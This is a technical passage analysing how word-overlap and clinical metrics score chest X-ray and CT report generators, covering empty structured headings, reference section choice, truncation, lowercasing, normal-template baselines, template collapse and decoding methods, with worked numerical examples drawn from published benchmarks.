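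Suppose the template has eight headings and the radiologist filled in four. Model A writes under the same four, scores 0.30 on each, and leaves the rest empty. Model B writes nothing at all. Model C does as well as A on the radiologist's four headings but also adds a normal statement, such as "no fracture", under each of the other four. A heading with text on only one side scores 0 for all three models. Their averages then depend on the rule for headings that are empty on both sides:

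| Model | Skip empty pairs | Count them as 0 | Count them as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the radiologist's four headings | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| B, silent | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C, all eight headings | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Model A's average is 0.15, 0.30 or 0.65 for the same text, depending on how empty pairs are handled. If they count as 1, the model that wrote nothing scores well above Model C, which wrote four partly correct sections and four harmless sentences. If they count as 0, Models A and C tie.

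A team can end up with one of these rules without choosing it. Suppose model A scores 0.30 on the filled headings for both BLEU and ROUGE-L. Scoring it heading by heading with the COCO tools then gives a ROUGE-L of 0.65. The tools' headline BLEU is pooled across all pairs, so the empty pairs add nothing to it, which amounts to skipping them.

Pooling in NLTK has a different side effect. To avoid dividing by zero, Lee and colleagues set the minimum number of n-grams per text at 1, so a blank text adds one unmatched n-gram of each length to the pooled total. This barely changes the score for the ten reports above, where BLEU-1 is 0.898 instead of 0.900, but the effect is larger for short sections. Suppose a model copies the radiologist's report exactly, with eight words under each of four headings and four other headings correctly left blank. sacreBLEU gives a pooled BLEU-4 of 1.00. NLTK adds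 four unmatched n-grams at each length, so the four precisions become 32/36, 28/32, 24/28 and 20/24. Their geometric mean is 0.86, so the correct blanks lower a perfect report's score by 14%.

### Arguments for each rule

Counting an empty pair as 1 is reasonable because the model was right to leave the heading blank, and a metric should reward that like any other agreement. But the average then depends on the template as much as on the model. Adding eight headings that neither the model nor the reference uses raises model A's average from 0.65 to 0.825 with the same text.

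Counting the pair as 0 cannot inflate a score, and most of the packages above do it by default, but it lowers the score of a model that correctly leaves a section empty. In the example, even a perfect copy of the radiologist's report would average 0.50, and eight more unused headings would halve model A's score of 0.15.

Skipping the pair avoids both distortions, because unused headings have no effect and a perfect copy scores 1. However, models are then averaged over different sets of headings, four for A and eight for C. Some teams might prefer to score only the headings in the reference, which keeps the set fixed, but a model can then invent findings under the other headings without lowering its score. Model C would get 0.30, the same as A. Skipping only the pairs that are empty on both sides seems the best of these options for an average, especially if the team also publishes how many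 headings each model missed or added.

Giving 0 to a section that only the model filled discourages invention, but it can also penalize true statements, because radiologists often leave out normal observations. If the radiologist left the section blank, "the lungs are clear" and "large pneumothorax" both score 0, although only the second could send a healthy patient for emergency treatment.

The scores can also mislead when the radiologist filled in a section and the model left it blank. If the reference under "Pleura" is "small right pleural effusion", a blank scores 0. The false statement "no pleural effusion" shares two words with the reference and gets a BLEU-1 of 0.48 and a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.57. Any stock sentence that shares a word with the reference scores higher than a blank, so these scores reward guessing. The blank is probably safer for a doctor, because the omission is visible.

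Scoring a completely blank report as 0 in an average of per-report scores, and publishing the number of blanks, counts the failures and lets readers see how much they lowered the average. Some teams may want to leave these studies out because a software crash reveals little about how well the system reads X-rays. However, the system may fail most often on the hardest images, so excluding those studies could make the test set easier.

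### A benchmark with eight headings

Delbrouck, Xu and colleagues had to settle these questions for a public benchmark in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation* (2025). They used GPT-4 to rewrite free-text reports from two large chest X-ray collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert Plus, in a fixed format, and five radiologists reviewed 464 of the rewritten reports. The format puts findings under eight headings. Six cover parts of the body: the lungs and airways, the pleura (the lining around the lungs), the heart and blood vessels, the centre of the chest, the bones and muscles, and the abdomen. The seventh is for inserted devices such as catheters, and the eighth is for all other findings.

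The impression becomes a numbered list, with the most important item first. The benchmark has 409,927 impressions but only 184,542 findings sections, mainly because reports in CheXpert Plus often have no findings section.

For the findings, Delbrouck and colleagues give a score of 0 to any heading that appears in only the reference or only the candidate. Their rule does not cover headings absent from both, which presumably drop out of the average, as in the "skip" column above.

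They tested four report generators and measured how well each one picked the right headings, so we can estimate the effect of the zeros. If P and R are a model's precision and recall for headings, then of all the headings that appear in either report, the share that appears in both is 1 ÷ (1/P + 1/R − 1). The rest score 0 automatically. Dividing the published ROUGE-L by that share gives a rough ROUGE-L for the headings that both reports contain. The figures below are percentages for the test set of 1,459 reports.

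| Model | Heading precision | Heading recall | Share in both reports | ROUGE-L, published | ROUGE-L on shared headings, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2 | 75.6 | 86.2 | 67 | 23.2 | 34 |
| CheXagent | 77.1 | 82.6 | 66 | 19.7 | 30 |
| CheXpert-Plus | 72.8 | 86.2 | 65 | 19.0 | 29 |
| RaDialog | 69.5 | 70.1 | 54 | 17.5 | 33 |

The estimate assumes that every heading counts equally, and the published precision and recall are weighted averages, so it could be off by several points. Still, between a third and almost half of the headings seem to score 0 because one of the two reports leaves them blank. RaDialog comes last on the published ROUGE-L but might come second on the headings it shares with the radiologist. Its low score would then come largely from its choice of headings. That choice matters, but the separate heading scores already measure it.

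The zeros also affect the paper's conclusion that structured findings are harder to generate than impressions, which Delbrouck and colleagues infer from the lower scores on findings. For CheXpert-Plus, ROUGE-L is 19.0 on findings and 28.0 on impressions. Impressions get no automatic zeros because they have no headings, and the estimated findings score of 29 for shared headings would close the gap. The BLEU gap is much wider, at 3.5 against 14.8, and the same correction raises the findings score only to about 5.4.

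### Matching items by position

Delbrouck and colleagues score each text in two ways. In the unaligned setting, they compare all the statements in an impression, or under one heading, as a single block. In the aligned setting, they compare the first generated statement with the first reference statement, the second with the second, and so on.

CheXpert-Plus has the highest BLEU on impressions in the unaligned setting, and most of it disappears in the aligned one:

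| CheXpert-Plus, test set | Unaligned | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Impression, BLEU | 14.84 | 3.78 |
| Impression, ROUGE-L | 28.01 | 16.77 |
| Findings, BLEU | 3.51 | 3.21 |
| Findings, ROUGE-L | 18.97 | 16.89 |

The main cause is that items are compared by position. If the radiologist's impression is "1. small right pleural effusion, 2. no pneumothorax" and the model writes the same two items in the opposite order, BLEU-1 is 1 when the impression is scored as a block but 0 when it is scored item by item, because no words match. One extra item at the top of the model's list has almost the same effect, because it moves every later item down one place and leaves the last one compared with a blank. Delbrouck and colleagues point out that impressions usually contain more statements than a single heading in the findings does, which explains why the findings scores drop so little.

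The argument for alignment is that order matters in an impression, because the most urgent item should come first. A model that lists a collapsed lung below an old rib fracture deserves to lose points. But swapping two trivial items lowers the aligned score just as much, and a single omission near the top can lower it as much as getting everything wrong. Alignment also cuts the text into pieces so short that BLEU-4 fails even on perfect matches. If the benchmark uses BLEU-4, the usual version, this may be why BLEU falls by 75% on impressions and ROUGE-L by only 40%.

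### Other rules for structured reports

In *Structuring Radiology Reports*, Moll, Fay and colleagues (2025) study a related task, in which a model reorganises a radiologist's free-text report under headings. They compute each metric separately for every organ system and average over "all identified systems". It is unclear whether this means the systems in the candidate, in the reference or in either. If it means those in the candidate, a model that wrote only its best section and scored 0.60 on it would also average 0.60 for the whole report. Their scores are therefore hard to compare with those of the benchmark above, even for the same metric.

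Li and colleagues score the JSON fields instead of word overlap, but blank fields still cause problems. Their score compares the diseases that the two reports list as present and as absent, then checks the probability, severity and location of each disease that both list as present. Read literally, the formulas give 1 for a severity missing from both reports, because the two blanks are equal, but 0 for a location missing from both, because the model predicted none. A finding that needs no location can therefore get at most two thirds of the marks for detail.

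Reports on healthy patients pose the larger problem. If neither report lists a disease as present, precision and recall for present diseases are both 0 ÷ 0, and Li and colleagues give no rule for this case. If the software counts the undefined parts as 0, a perfect report on a healthy patient gets 0.5 for disease prediction and 0 for detail, which averages to 0.25. If it counts them as 1, the same report gets 1.

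## Which part of the radiologist's report is the output compared with?

Research teams differ in which part of the radiologist's report they use as the reference. *Diagnostic Captioning* (Pavlopoulos, Kougia and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, found that some teams used the findings, some used the impression and some joined the two. The findings are the usual choice. *CXPMRG Bench* (2025), a benchmark of report generators, uses them for their "precise and relevant medical report information". The choice affects the length of the reference. It also affects which patients are in the test, because many reports lack one of the sections.

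### Reports that lack a section

Pavlopoulos and colleagues counted the sections in MIMIC-CXR and in IU X-ray, a smaller public collection from Indiana University. Some papers call the Indiana collection OpenI or Open-i, after the image search engine that distributes it.

| Collection | Reports | With findings | With impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| IU X-ray | 3,851 | 3,337 (87%) | 3,820 (99%) |
| MIMIC-CXR | 227,835 | 149,758 (66%) | 187,793 (82%) |

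A third of the MIMIC-CXR reports therefore give a team that scores findings nothing to compare with.

Impressions outnumber findings sections by a wider margin in CheXpert Plus than in MIMIC-CXR. The structured benchmark by Delbrouck and colleagues, which merges the two datasets, has 409,927 impressions and 184,542 findings sections. Subtracting the MIMIC-CXR counts in the table suggests that CheXpert Plus supplied about 220,000 of the impressions and only about 35,000 of the findings sections. This is a rough estimate, since the two teams may have filtered the reports differently.

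Counts for the same collection also vary. In *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020) extracted 155,716 findings sections from MIMIC-CXR, nearly 6,000 more than Pavlopoulos and colleagues. The difference could come from the extraction program, the release of the dataset or both.

### A correct report scored against the wrong section

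Suppose the radiologist wrote 50 words of findings and a 15-word impression. These proportions are typical. Nicolson, Dowling and Koopman (2023) found in *e-Health CSIRO at RadSum23* that the findings make up, on average, 75.4% of the text in MIMIC-CXR training reports that have both sections.

Each candidate in the table below copies the radiologist's words exactly, so every point it loses comes from the choice of section.

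| Candidate | Reference | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L, F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings and impression (65 words) | Findings (50 words) | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Findings (50 words) | Findings and impression (65 words) | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Impression (15 words) | Findings and impression (65 words) | 0.04 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

If the reference contains only the findings, and the candidate's findings section already matches every word in it, a correct impression can't earn any points. Even if the impression repeats words from the findings, clipping counts each word in the reference only once.

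In practice, generated reports match only part of the reference, and a mismatch in sections can then raise a score too. Suppose a system's 50-word findings section matches 20 words of a 50-word reference, in order. It scores 0.40 on all three metrics, ignoring METEOR's penalty for word order. The system then adds a 15-word impression that matches 3 more words in the reference. BLEU-1 falls to 0.35, ROUGE-L stays at 0.40 and METEOR rises to 0.45.

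### Which patients stay in the test set

The official test split of MIMIC-CXR has 3,269 studies, according to *Prompt-Guided Generation of Structured Chest X-Ray Report Using a Pre-trained LLM* (2024). Miura and colleagues kept the 2,347 studies with a findings section, while *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* reports 2,346 such studies. Teams that score findings drop about 28% of the test studies. Nicolson and colleagues kept only studies that had both a findings and an impression section and no more than five X-rays. That left 1,624 studies, about half of the split.

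Radiologists probably skip the findings section more often for some kinds of examination than for others. For a quick follow-up image to check a tube, for example, a radiologist might write one short paragraph and call it the impression. If so, the studies left after excluding reports without findings include a smaller share of these examinations than the hospital's normal workload does.

The effect on the average could be large, but it is hard to measure because nobody can score a report against findings that the radiologist never wrote. Suppose a system has a ROUGE-L of 0.30 on the 2,347 studies and would have scored 0.20 on the other 922 if they had findings sections. Its average over the whole split would be 0.27. That 0.03 difference is much larger than the 0.002 that separates five of the earlier systems in the comparison by Tanida and colleagues. Keeping the 922 studies with blank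 references would distort the average even more, lowering it to 0.22, because each would score 0.

Tanida and colleagues also changed the unit of the test from studies to images. They used Chest ImaGenome, a version of MIMIC-CXR with labelled anatomical regions and its own training and test split. Of its 47,389 test images, 32,711 have a report with a findings section. The official test split has only 3,269 studies, so most of those images must come from studies that the official split assigns to training or validation. A system trained on the official training data would already have been trained on many of them. *Carving Radiology Reports at Their Evidential Joints* uses the same 32,711 images, so its scores are easier to compare with Tanida and colleagues' than with scores on the 2,347 studies.

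### References cut to a maximum length

Some teams also edit the reference before scoring. R2Gen, a 2020 report generator whose code many later teams reused, shortens the radiologists' reports. In the project's issues, listed in Ecosyste.ms' *zhjohnchan/r2gen issues and pull requests*, a user asked, "Why do you truncate the ground-truth reports for evaluation?"

R2GenRL, a successor to R2Gen, limits reports to 60 tokens by default, according to a copy of its code on uithub. The default dataset is IU X-ray, and users can set a different limit for MIMIC-CXR. A limit of 60 would truncate many MIMIC-CXR reports, which average 57.5 words in the 2023 review by Liu and colleagues.

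For example, of two error-free candidates, one might copy the first 60 words of a 100-word findings section and the other might copy all 100.

| Candidate | Reference | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L, F1 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 60 words | All 100 words | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| First 60 words | First 60 words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 100 words | All 100 words | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 100 words | First 60 words | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.94 |

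Cutting the reference gives the incomplete report a perfect score and lowers the score of the complete one. If the cut removes the radiologist's last sentence, which describes a rib fracture, a system that reports the fracture loses precision, while one that misses it gets no penalty. Nicolson and colleagues avoided this problem by keeping the radiologists' reports at full length.

R2GenRL's code also has a cutoff for rare words, set to three occurrences by default. If a team passes the references through the same vocabulary, a placeholder for unknown words can replace an unusual diagnosis. A candidate that names the diagnosis correctly then gets no match for it.

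IU X-ray also contains placeholders, because the software that removed patients' details replaced some harmless words with "XXXX". Pavlopoulos and colleagues found sentences such as "Cardiomediastinal silhouette is XXXX". A generator trained on these reports can raise its score by writing "XXXX" in the right place. Deleting the placeholders would prevent this but shorten the references, so two teams that handle them differently compare their output with different texts.

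### Capital letters

Lowercasing the text is a smaller edit, but it can change which system ranks first. If the radiologist wrote "The heart size is normal" and the candidate says "Heart size is normal", a case-sensitive program matches three of the candidate's four words, but after lowercasing it matches all four.

The rise in BLEU-1 that Tanida and colleagues got from lowercasing, described earlier, moved their system from fifth of nine in their table to first. Lowercasing also raised its BLEU-4 from 0.126 to 0.135, which widened its lead over the best earlier system from 2% to 9%.

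Tanida and colleagues tried lowercasing the references because the two strongest earlier systems on BLEU had probably done the same. One team described this step in its paper. The other had not published its code, so Tanida and colleagues inferred the step from the sample reports. METEOR ignores case, so lowercasing does not affect its scores.

### How ReXrank separates the two tasks

A single team can avoid many of these differences by running every system itself. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) did this for their public leaderboard, *ReXrank*, running 16 models from 10 institutions on four test sets: the 2,347 MIMIC-CXR studies, 590 studies from IU X-ray, 200 from CheXpert Plus and 10,000 from ReXGradient, a private collection from 67 US medical sites.

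ReXrank has two rankings for each test set. The findings ranking includes all 16 models. The combined ranking covers findings and impression together and includes only the six models that can write both. ReXrank ranks models by RadCliQ. Of its eight metrics, only BLEU-2 measures word overlap alone.

BLEU-2 scores for two of the models show how much the choice of section matters. MedVersa is a single model that writes the whole report, while CheXpertPlus_CheX_MIMIC uses two models, one for each section.

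| Test set | MedVersa, findings | CheXpertPlus pair, findings | MedVersa, combined | CheXpertPlus pair, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXGradient | **0.21** | 0.17 | 0.17 | **0.20** |
| MIMIC-CXR | **0.21** | 0.14 | **0.19** | 0.17 |
| IU X-ray | **0.21** | 0.20 | 0.20 | **0.24** |
| CheXpert Plus | 0.13 | **0.15** | 0.09 | **0.14** |

On ReXGradient and IU X-ray, MedVersa has a higher BLEU-2 than the CheXpertPlus pair for findings but a lower one for the combined report. Its RadCliQ score is better than the pair's in both rankings on both test sets. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having a separate model for each section helps the pair. Report length could also contribute, but the tables don't include it.

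Separate rankings don't solve the problem of missing sections. The combined ranking on MIMIC-CXR apparently uses all 2,347 studies with findings, but only 1,624 studies met Nicolson and colleagues' conditions. If so, as many as 723 references may have no impression, and a model that correctly writes one would lose points, as in the first row of the mismatch table.

On CheXpert Plus, the missing section is more likely to be the findings. BERTScore compares texts by the meaning a language model assigns to their words. On the leaderboard, MedVersa's BERTScore is 0.32 for findings and 0.01 for the combined report, and none of the other five models scores above 0.02 on the combined report. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low results on CheXpert Plus to its different data and small size, but the same models do much better on the findings from the same collection. A likelier cause is that many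 of the combined references contain only an impression.

*Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* describes a later round of ReXrank that added eight models to the original 16, using the same protocol and the 10,000 ReXGradient studies.

### Why scores from two papers may not be comparable

Two papers can report ROUGE-L on MIMIC-CXR for very different tasks. In the 2023 competition that Nicolson and colleagues entered, systems were given the radiologist's findings and wrote the impression. The best ROUGE-L on MIMIC-CXR was 0.479. In the comparison by Tanida and colleagues, systems wrote the findings from the image, and the best score was 0.285. The gap is little evidence of which systems read X-rays better, because summarising a radiologist's text is a different and probably easier task.

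The competition also had a hidden test set from CheXpert, on which the best ROUGE-L fell to 0.350. The findings in that set averaged 68 words, against 48 in the MIMIC-CXR training data, so Nicolson and colleagues guessed that its impressions would be longer too. In one experiment, they strongly encouraged their model to write longer impressions and banned repeated three-word phrases. On the hidden set, BLEU-4 nearly doubled, from 0.015 to 0.029, but ROUGE-L fell from 0.185 to 0.155. RadGraph F1, which compares medical terms and the relations between them, also fell, from 0.203 to 0.176, while the F1 for five common findings rose from 0.467 to 0.490. Reporting only BLEU-4 would have made the change look like a clear improvement.

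Test sets from IU X-ray vary even more in size. ReXrank follows R2Gen's split and uses 590 studies, Miura and colleagues used 3,335, and *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* uses 3,198. A GitHub repository that reuses R2Gen's instructions warns that results on IU X-ray vary widely because the collection is small. Pavlopoulos and colleagues found that nearly a quarter of the findings sections in IU X-ray match another report's word for word, which makes high overlap scores easier to get.

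Older results may come from a different release of the data. *Clinically Accurate Chest X-Ray Report Generation* (2019) used an early version of MIMIC-CXR that predates the official split.

The averaging method changes the comparison even when the outputs and the report section are the same. *SDR* (2026) reports BLEU-4 for the findings in MIMIC-CXR both per report and pooled. One version of its four-billion-parameter model scored 0.111 per report and 0.124 pooled, while another scored 0.098 and 0.084. The first version's lead is therefore 13% per report and 48% pooled.

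Finally, two teams can give the same system different inputs. In ReXrank, Zhang and colleagues gave MAIRA-2 the reason for the examination and other text along with the images. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* tested every system on images only. Both papers used GREEN, a clinical metric in which a language model counts errors. On almost the same MIMIC-CXR studies, MAIRA-2 scored 0.22 in ReXrank and 0.31 in the later paper. Two other systems, RaDialog and the one by Tanida and colleagues, each scored 0.27 in both. The scoring was therefore probably consistent, and MAIRA-2's scores more likely differ because of how each team ran it.

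## When does a clinically weaker report outscore a better one?

Even when two systems are scored with the same script against the same references, the clinically weaker one can score higher. The extreme case is a program that ignores the image and outputs the same normal template for every patient. Its score is a baseline that any system that reads X-rays should easily beat.

### Why a normal template scores well

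In *Inspecting state of the art performance and NLP metrics*, Pino, Parra and colleagues (2020) compare a radiologist's report from IU X-ray with a possible template. The radiologist described an enlarged heart and overinflated lungs with flattened diaphragms, and ruled out a pneumothorax and an effusion. The template has a normal heart, clear lungs and the same two negative findings. Two of its three sentences are wrong, yet it scores 0.56 on BLEU (the average of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4) and 0.676 on ROUGE-L.

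Both numbers follow from the formulas if each full stop counts as a word. The template then has 21 words and the reference 23, and 15 of them match in the same order: "the cardiac silhouette is", "the lungs are", the five words of the last sentence and three full stops. With β = 1.2, ROUGE-L is 2.44 × 15 ÷ (21 + 1.44 × 23) = 0.676. The brevity penalty is 0.91, so it lowers BLEU by only 9%. The matching words would fit almost any patient's report, and none of them describes what is wrong with this patient.

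Pooled BLEU also favours the template because it calculates the brevity penalty from total lengths over the whole test set. A template as long as the average reference therefore has a brevity penalty of 1, which doesn't lower its score, even though it is shorter than some references.

Pino and colleagues compared a template and other trivial outputs with four published systems on IU X-ray:

| Output | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L |
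|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed normal report | 0.455 | 0.165 | 0.357 |
| A random training report | 0.362 | 0.075 | 0.264 |
| The 50 commonest words in random order | 0.375 | 0.000 | 0.224 |
| Four published systems, range | 0.330–0.482 | 0.081–0.189 | 0.311–0.380 |

The fixed report beat two of the four systems on BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, and three of them on BLEU-4. Even the shuffled list of common words beat two of the systems on BLEU-1. The published scores come from the original papers, so gaps of a few thousandths mean little, but none of the four systems scored far above text unrelated to the image.

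The fixed report also nearly matched the best published result in the comparison on disease-label accuracy, scoring 0.915 against 0.916 over 14 categories, because most diseases are absent in most patients. Its AUC, which measures how well an output separates patients with a disease from those without it, was exactly 0.5, the value for guessing.

### How the floor depends on the patients

Pino and colleagues report that about 76% of the sentences in IU X-ray describe no abnormality, and a template scores best where references are mostly normal. *Radiological Report Generation as Grounded Set Prediction* includes three simple baselines on MIMIC-CXR and IU X-ray (also called OpenI). The first is a fixed normal report, the second is the most common findings section in a sample of MIMIC-CXR training reports, and the third is a findings section drawn at random from that sample for each study.

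The paper scores these floors with clinical metrics rather than BLEU, ROUGE-L or METEOR. The metrics include GREEN, which counts errors, and an F1 score for agreement on 14 disease labels. The table also includes the paper's own system, CheXTR, which predicts a list of findings and then turns it into a report using either fixed sentences or a small language model.

| Output | GREEN, MIMIC-CXR | GREEN, OpenI | Label F1, MIMIC-CXR | Label F1, OpenI |
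|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed normal report | 0.160 | 0.615 | 0.037 | 0.420 |
| Most common training report | 0.188 | **0.649** | 0.037 | 0.420 |
| Random training report | 0.142 | 0.300 | 0.238 | 0.136 |
| MedGemma | 0.280 | **0.649** | 0.458 | 0.491 |
| CheXOne | 0.317 | 0.608 | 0.592 | 0.549 |
| CheXTR, fixed sentences | 0.289 | 0.510 | **0.626** | **0.556** |
| CheXTR, language model | **0.320** | 0.586 | 0.606 | 0.549 |

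On MIMIC-CXR, only one of the ten existing systems in the comparison, the general-purpose model InternVL3, has a lower GREEN than the most common training report. On OpenI, no system that received one frontal image per study scored higher than that report. CheXTR with fixed sentences agrees best with the radiologists on disease labels there, but its GREEN is 0.14 below that of the most common report, which was chosen without any image. When the systems received all the images of each study, one of them, Qwen3.5, scored higher than the report, with a GREEN of 0.669.

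The label scores help explain the difference between the collections. A fixed normal report can be right about only one of the 14 categories, "No Finding". Its F1 averaged over the categories is 0.040 on OpenI, so its F1 on "No Finding" must be about 14 × 0.040 = 0.56. Its recall there is 1, so its precision is about 0.39, and the labeller therefore assigns "No Finding" to an estimated 39% of the OpenI references. The same calculation for MIMIC-CXR, where the average F1 is 0.008, gives about 6%.

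Most OpenI studies have a finding by the labeller's strict standard, but completely normal studies are about six times as common there as in the MIMIC-CXR test set. Many of the other OpenI reports probably mention one minor finding among several normal sentences, so a template would match them almost as well. A ROUGE-L of 0.35 on IU X-ray is therefore weak evidence that a system reads images, while the same score is harder to get with a fixed text on MIMIC-CXR. In a 2021 study described below, a fixed report had a ROUGE-L of 0.366 on IU X-ray and 0.201 on MIMIC-CXR.

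### Trained systems that fall back on a template

A trained system can end up close to this floor on its own. Most of the words it learns to predict belong to sentences describing normal findings, so if the image signal is weak, the safest prediction is the usual text for a normal scan. Maye-Lasserre, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Reports or Repeating Templates?*, call this failure template collapse and look for it in systems that write reports on chest CT scans.

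One of these systems, CT-CHAT, wrote the same normal report for 28.9% of the test cases, and another, SAMF, did so for 20.8%. The corresponding share among the radiologists' own reports was 0.8%. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues compared these systems with their own, CLarGen, which detects 18 kinds of abnormality with a separate classifier, retrieves reports of similar patients, and gives the detected abnormalities and retrieved reports to a language model that writes the new report.

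| System | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR | F1 for 18 abnormalities | Recall, rarest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT-CHAT | **0.277** | 0.382 | **0.399** | 0.189 | 0.035 |
| SAMF | 0.269 | **0.388** | 0.388 | 0.097 | 0.000 |
| CLarGen | 0.208 | 0.298 | 0.335 | **0.486** | **0.628** |

CLarGen scores lower than both SAMF and CT-CHAT on every word-overlap metric. SAMF, which has the highest ROUGE-L, never reported any of the rarest abnormalities. The labels come from an automatic program, but CLarGen's F1 lead over CT-CHAT stayed between 0.28 and 0.32 with four different label extractors. CT-CHAT has higher precision (0.493 against 0.405), so a larger share of what it reports is correct, but it reports so little that its recall is only 0.164.

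The comparison doesn't include report lengths, so length could contribute to CLarGen's lower scores, but it can't easily account for all of the loss. CLarGen's ROUGE-L is 78% of CT-CHAT's. If extra words alone had caused that drop, and CT-CHAT's reports were as long as the references, CLarGen's METEOR would be about 95% of CT-CHAT's, because METEOR barely penalises extra text. It is 84%, so CLarGen's reports probably also share fewer words with the references.

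An experiment on CLarGen's inputs makes the effect of wording clearer. Maye-Lasserre and colleagues varied what the language model received:

| Input to the language model | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | F1 for 18 abnormalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | **0.329** | **0.385** | 0.294 |
| Retrieved reports only | 0.190 | 0.324 | 0.417 |
| Detected abnormalities and retrieved reports | 0.210 | 0.310 | **0.497** |
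| Detected abnormalities only | 0.002 | 0.120 | 0.408 |

The image-only version has the best BLEU-4 and the worst F1. It was also the only one whose language model Maye-Lasserre and colleagues fine-tuned on the collection's reports, so it had learned their phrasing. The version in the last row had information on which abnormalities to mention but no example of how these radiologists write, and its BLEU-4 is about 160 times lower. For length to explain that gap, padding would have to make the reports 160 times as long, or the reports would have to be about a sixth as long as the references to incur a large enough brevity penalty. A language model that writes a full findings section is unlikely to do either, so the gap probably comes from wording.

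Better image analysis doesn't necessarily fix the collapse. When Maye-Lasserre and colleagues gave a conventional generator three successively stronger image encoders, the F1 of a simple classifier on the same encoders rose from 0.385 to 0.512, but the F1 of the generated reports stayed between 0.184 and 0.193. The generator had access to the information about disease, but training it to predict the next word did little to make it use that information.

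### The same model with six ways of choosing words

The collapse can also depend on the decoding method, which researchers choose after training to turn a language model's probabilities for the next word into text. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable word. Beam search keeps several partial texts and returns the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities, and a higher temperature makes unlikely words more likely to be drawn.

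Parikh, Feragen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What VLMs Don't Say*, trained one chest X-ray model on 60,000 examples and ran it with six decoding methods on the same 2,000 studies, split equally between women and men. Because the model and the references were the same each time, all the differences below come from the decoding method.

| Decoding | Unique reports | ROUGE-L | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall |
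|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.3% | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Beam search | 0.5% | **0.30** | **0.81** | **0.76** |
| Sampling, temperature 0.3 | 36.3% | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Sampling, temperature 0.7 | 97.1% | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Sampling from the 50 likeliest words | 100% | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Sampling from the likeliest 90% of probability | 100% | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

Greedy decoding and beam search had the best ROUGE-L scores, but for 2,000 patients greedy decoding produced only about six different texts and beam search about ten, while 82% of the radiologists' reports were unique. The two methods used only 22 to 38 different terms, about 5% of the radiologists' vocabulary. Radiologists used words such as "mastectomy" and "AICD" (an implanted defibrillator) far more for one sex than the other, and the generated reports lost that association.

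Six texts can't describe the findings of 2,000 people, but the sampled reports aren't necessarily better, because sampling can add false content. Parikh and colleagues found that "pneumothorax" was about equally common in the radiologists' reports on women and men, but was strongly associated with men in reports sampled at low temperature. They counted words rather than findings, so some of those mentions could be statements that there was no pneumothorax. Still, RaTEScore, a clinical metric that compares medical terms, also fell with sampling, from 0.55 to as low as 0.44. A more specific report and a report with invented details would both be expected to have a lower ROUGE-L, and these data can't separate the two.

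They also don't rule out an effect of length. BERTScore recall hardly changed, while precision fell from 0.80 to about 0.70. So the sampled reports covered the references about as well as the repetitive ones did, but contained more material that the references lacked. Longer reports would produce this pattern, but so would reports of the same length with details that were wrong or not mentioned in the references. Average word counts for the six methods would help show which explanation is right.

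More varied reports don't always score lower. When LLaVA-Rad, another chest X-ray model, switched from greedy decoding to sampling, its share of unique reports doubled from 45.7% to 91.1%, while its text-similarity scores changed by at most 2%. Its greedy reports were already far less repetitive, so template reports may have the largest scoring advantage in systems that produce nearly the same report for every image.

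### Rewording a report without changing its findings

Template-based systems allow a cleaner comparison because a researcher can change the sentences without changing the diagnosis. *Clinically Correct Report Generation from Chest X-rays using Templates* (Pino, Parra and colleagues, 2021) describes one such system, CNN-TRG, which classifies an X-ray for 13 abnormalities and then picks a stock sentence for each, depending on whether it is present or absent. The researchers wrote two versions of these sentences. The single version has a separate sentence for every abnormality, while the grouped version merges absent ones into common phrases from the training reports, such as "The lungs are clear".

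| Output | BLEU, IU X-ray | ROUGE-L, IU X-ray | Label F1, IU X-ray | BLEU, MIMIC-CXR | ROUGE-L, MIMIC-CXR | Label F1, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-TRG, single | 0.167 | 0.282 | **0.239** | 0.080 | 0.151 | **0.428** |
| CNN-TRG, grouped | 0.273 | 0.352 | **0.239** | 0.094 | 0.185 | **0.428** |
| Fixed normal report | **0.297** | **0.366** | 0.038 | **0.137** | **0.201** | 0.021 |

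On IU X-ray, grouping raised BLEU by 63% and ROUGE-L by 25% without changing any patient's findings. The fixed normal report still outscored both versions on both collections, although its label F1 was close to zero.

Pino and colleagues attribute the gain from grouping to more common sentences. Grouping also makes reports shorter. In one of their examples, the single version runs to 47 words, mostly separate denials, against 21 in the radiologist's report. Suppose the grouped version replaced the seven statements about the lungs in that example, 27 words in all, with "The lungs are clear":

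| Version of the example | Words | Matched words | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-L, F1 | METEOR's Fmean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate sentences | 47 | 12 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| "The lungs are clear" | 24 | 11 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The shorter report matches one fewer word, but its BLEU-1 is almost 80% higher and its ROUGE-L is 50% higher. METEOR's Fmean is about the same. The gains come entirely from length, because the new phrase adds no matches. In other reports, where the radiologist also wrote "the lungs are clear", the wording would help too.

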